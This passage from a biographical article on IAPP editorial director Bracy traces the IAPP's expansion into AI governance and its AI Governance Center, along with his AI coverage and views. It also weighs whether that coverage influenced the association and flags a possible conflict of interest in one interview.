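The IAPP was expanding into AI governance at about the same time. Tech Brew (2023) reported in May that privacy executives from Microsoft, IBM and Google would advise the association's new AI Governance Center, which was to train privacy professionals to oversee AI. On 12 October IAPP (2023) named Ashley Casovan, formerly of the Responsible AI Institute, as the centre's first managing director. About a year later the association formally widened its mission to include AI governance, digital responsibility and cybersecurity law.

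The IAPP also broadened its main conference, calling the 2026 event "IAPP Global Summit 2026: Privacy | AI governance | Cybersecurity law". According to *IAPP Global Summit 2026*, a page from the regulatory news service MLex, it was the first time that "privacy" was not the only subject in the title. Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, wrote that AI governance no longer felt like an addition to a privacy conference. Her reading list from the event included an article by Bracy on Ireland's new data protection commissioner, so he was still covering data protection there.

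Bracy's AI coverage predates all of these changes. The emotion-detection episode came out two years before Tech Brew's report on the centre, and the Tudorache interview about six months before it. That order doesn't show that his work led the IAPP towards AI. As editorial director, he could have pushed for the change, but he and the association could also have been responding to the same news and demand from members.

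The expansion gave the IAPP a commercial interest in AI governance. When Bracy interviewed Casovan in September 2025 about what makes an AI governance professional, she was helping to develop the association's training, certification and conferences for that job. The two were colleagues discussing a profession their employer was helping to create, which is a reason to treat the interview's account of the demand for such people with some caution.

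### Bracy's own views

Bracy wrote most clearly about AI near the end of the 2021 IAPP essay on 9/11, saying that "we stand on a precipice" as companies adopt more powerful biometric technology and AI. Bracy thought people could use data for good, but that doing so would be difficult and would require transparency, diversity and inclusion as well as data protection and ethical frameworks.

Few people at the IAPP would object to this general hope about technology. It doesn't answer the questions Bracy later put to guests, such as how broadly to define AI or whether police should be able to use facial recognition. Tudorache spoke for himself when he said that only high-risk uses need regulation, as did Caroli in defending the Act.

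The episode introductions occasionally express more opinion than the news articles. The introduction to the Venkatasubramanian interview calls the White House blueprint "a must-read" for people working in AI governance and privacy, though this does not amount to endorsing its proposals.
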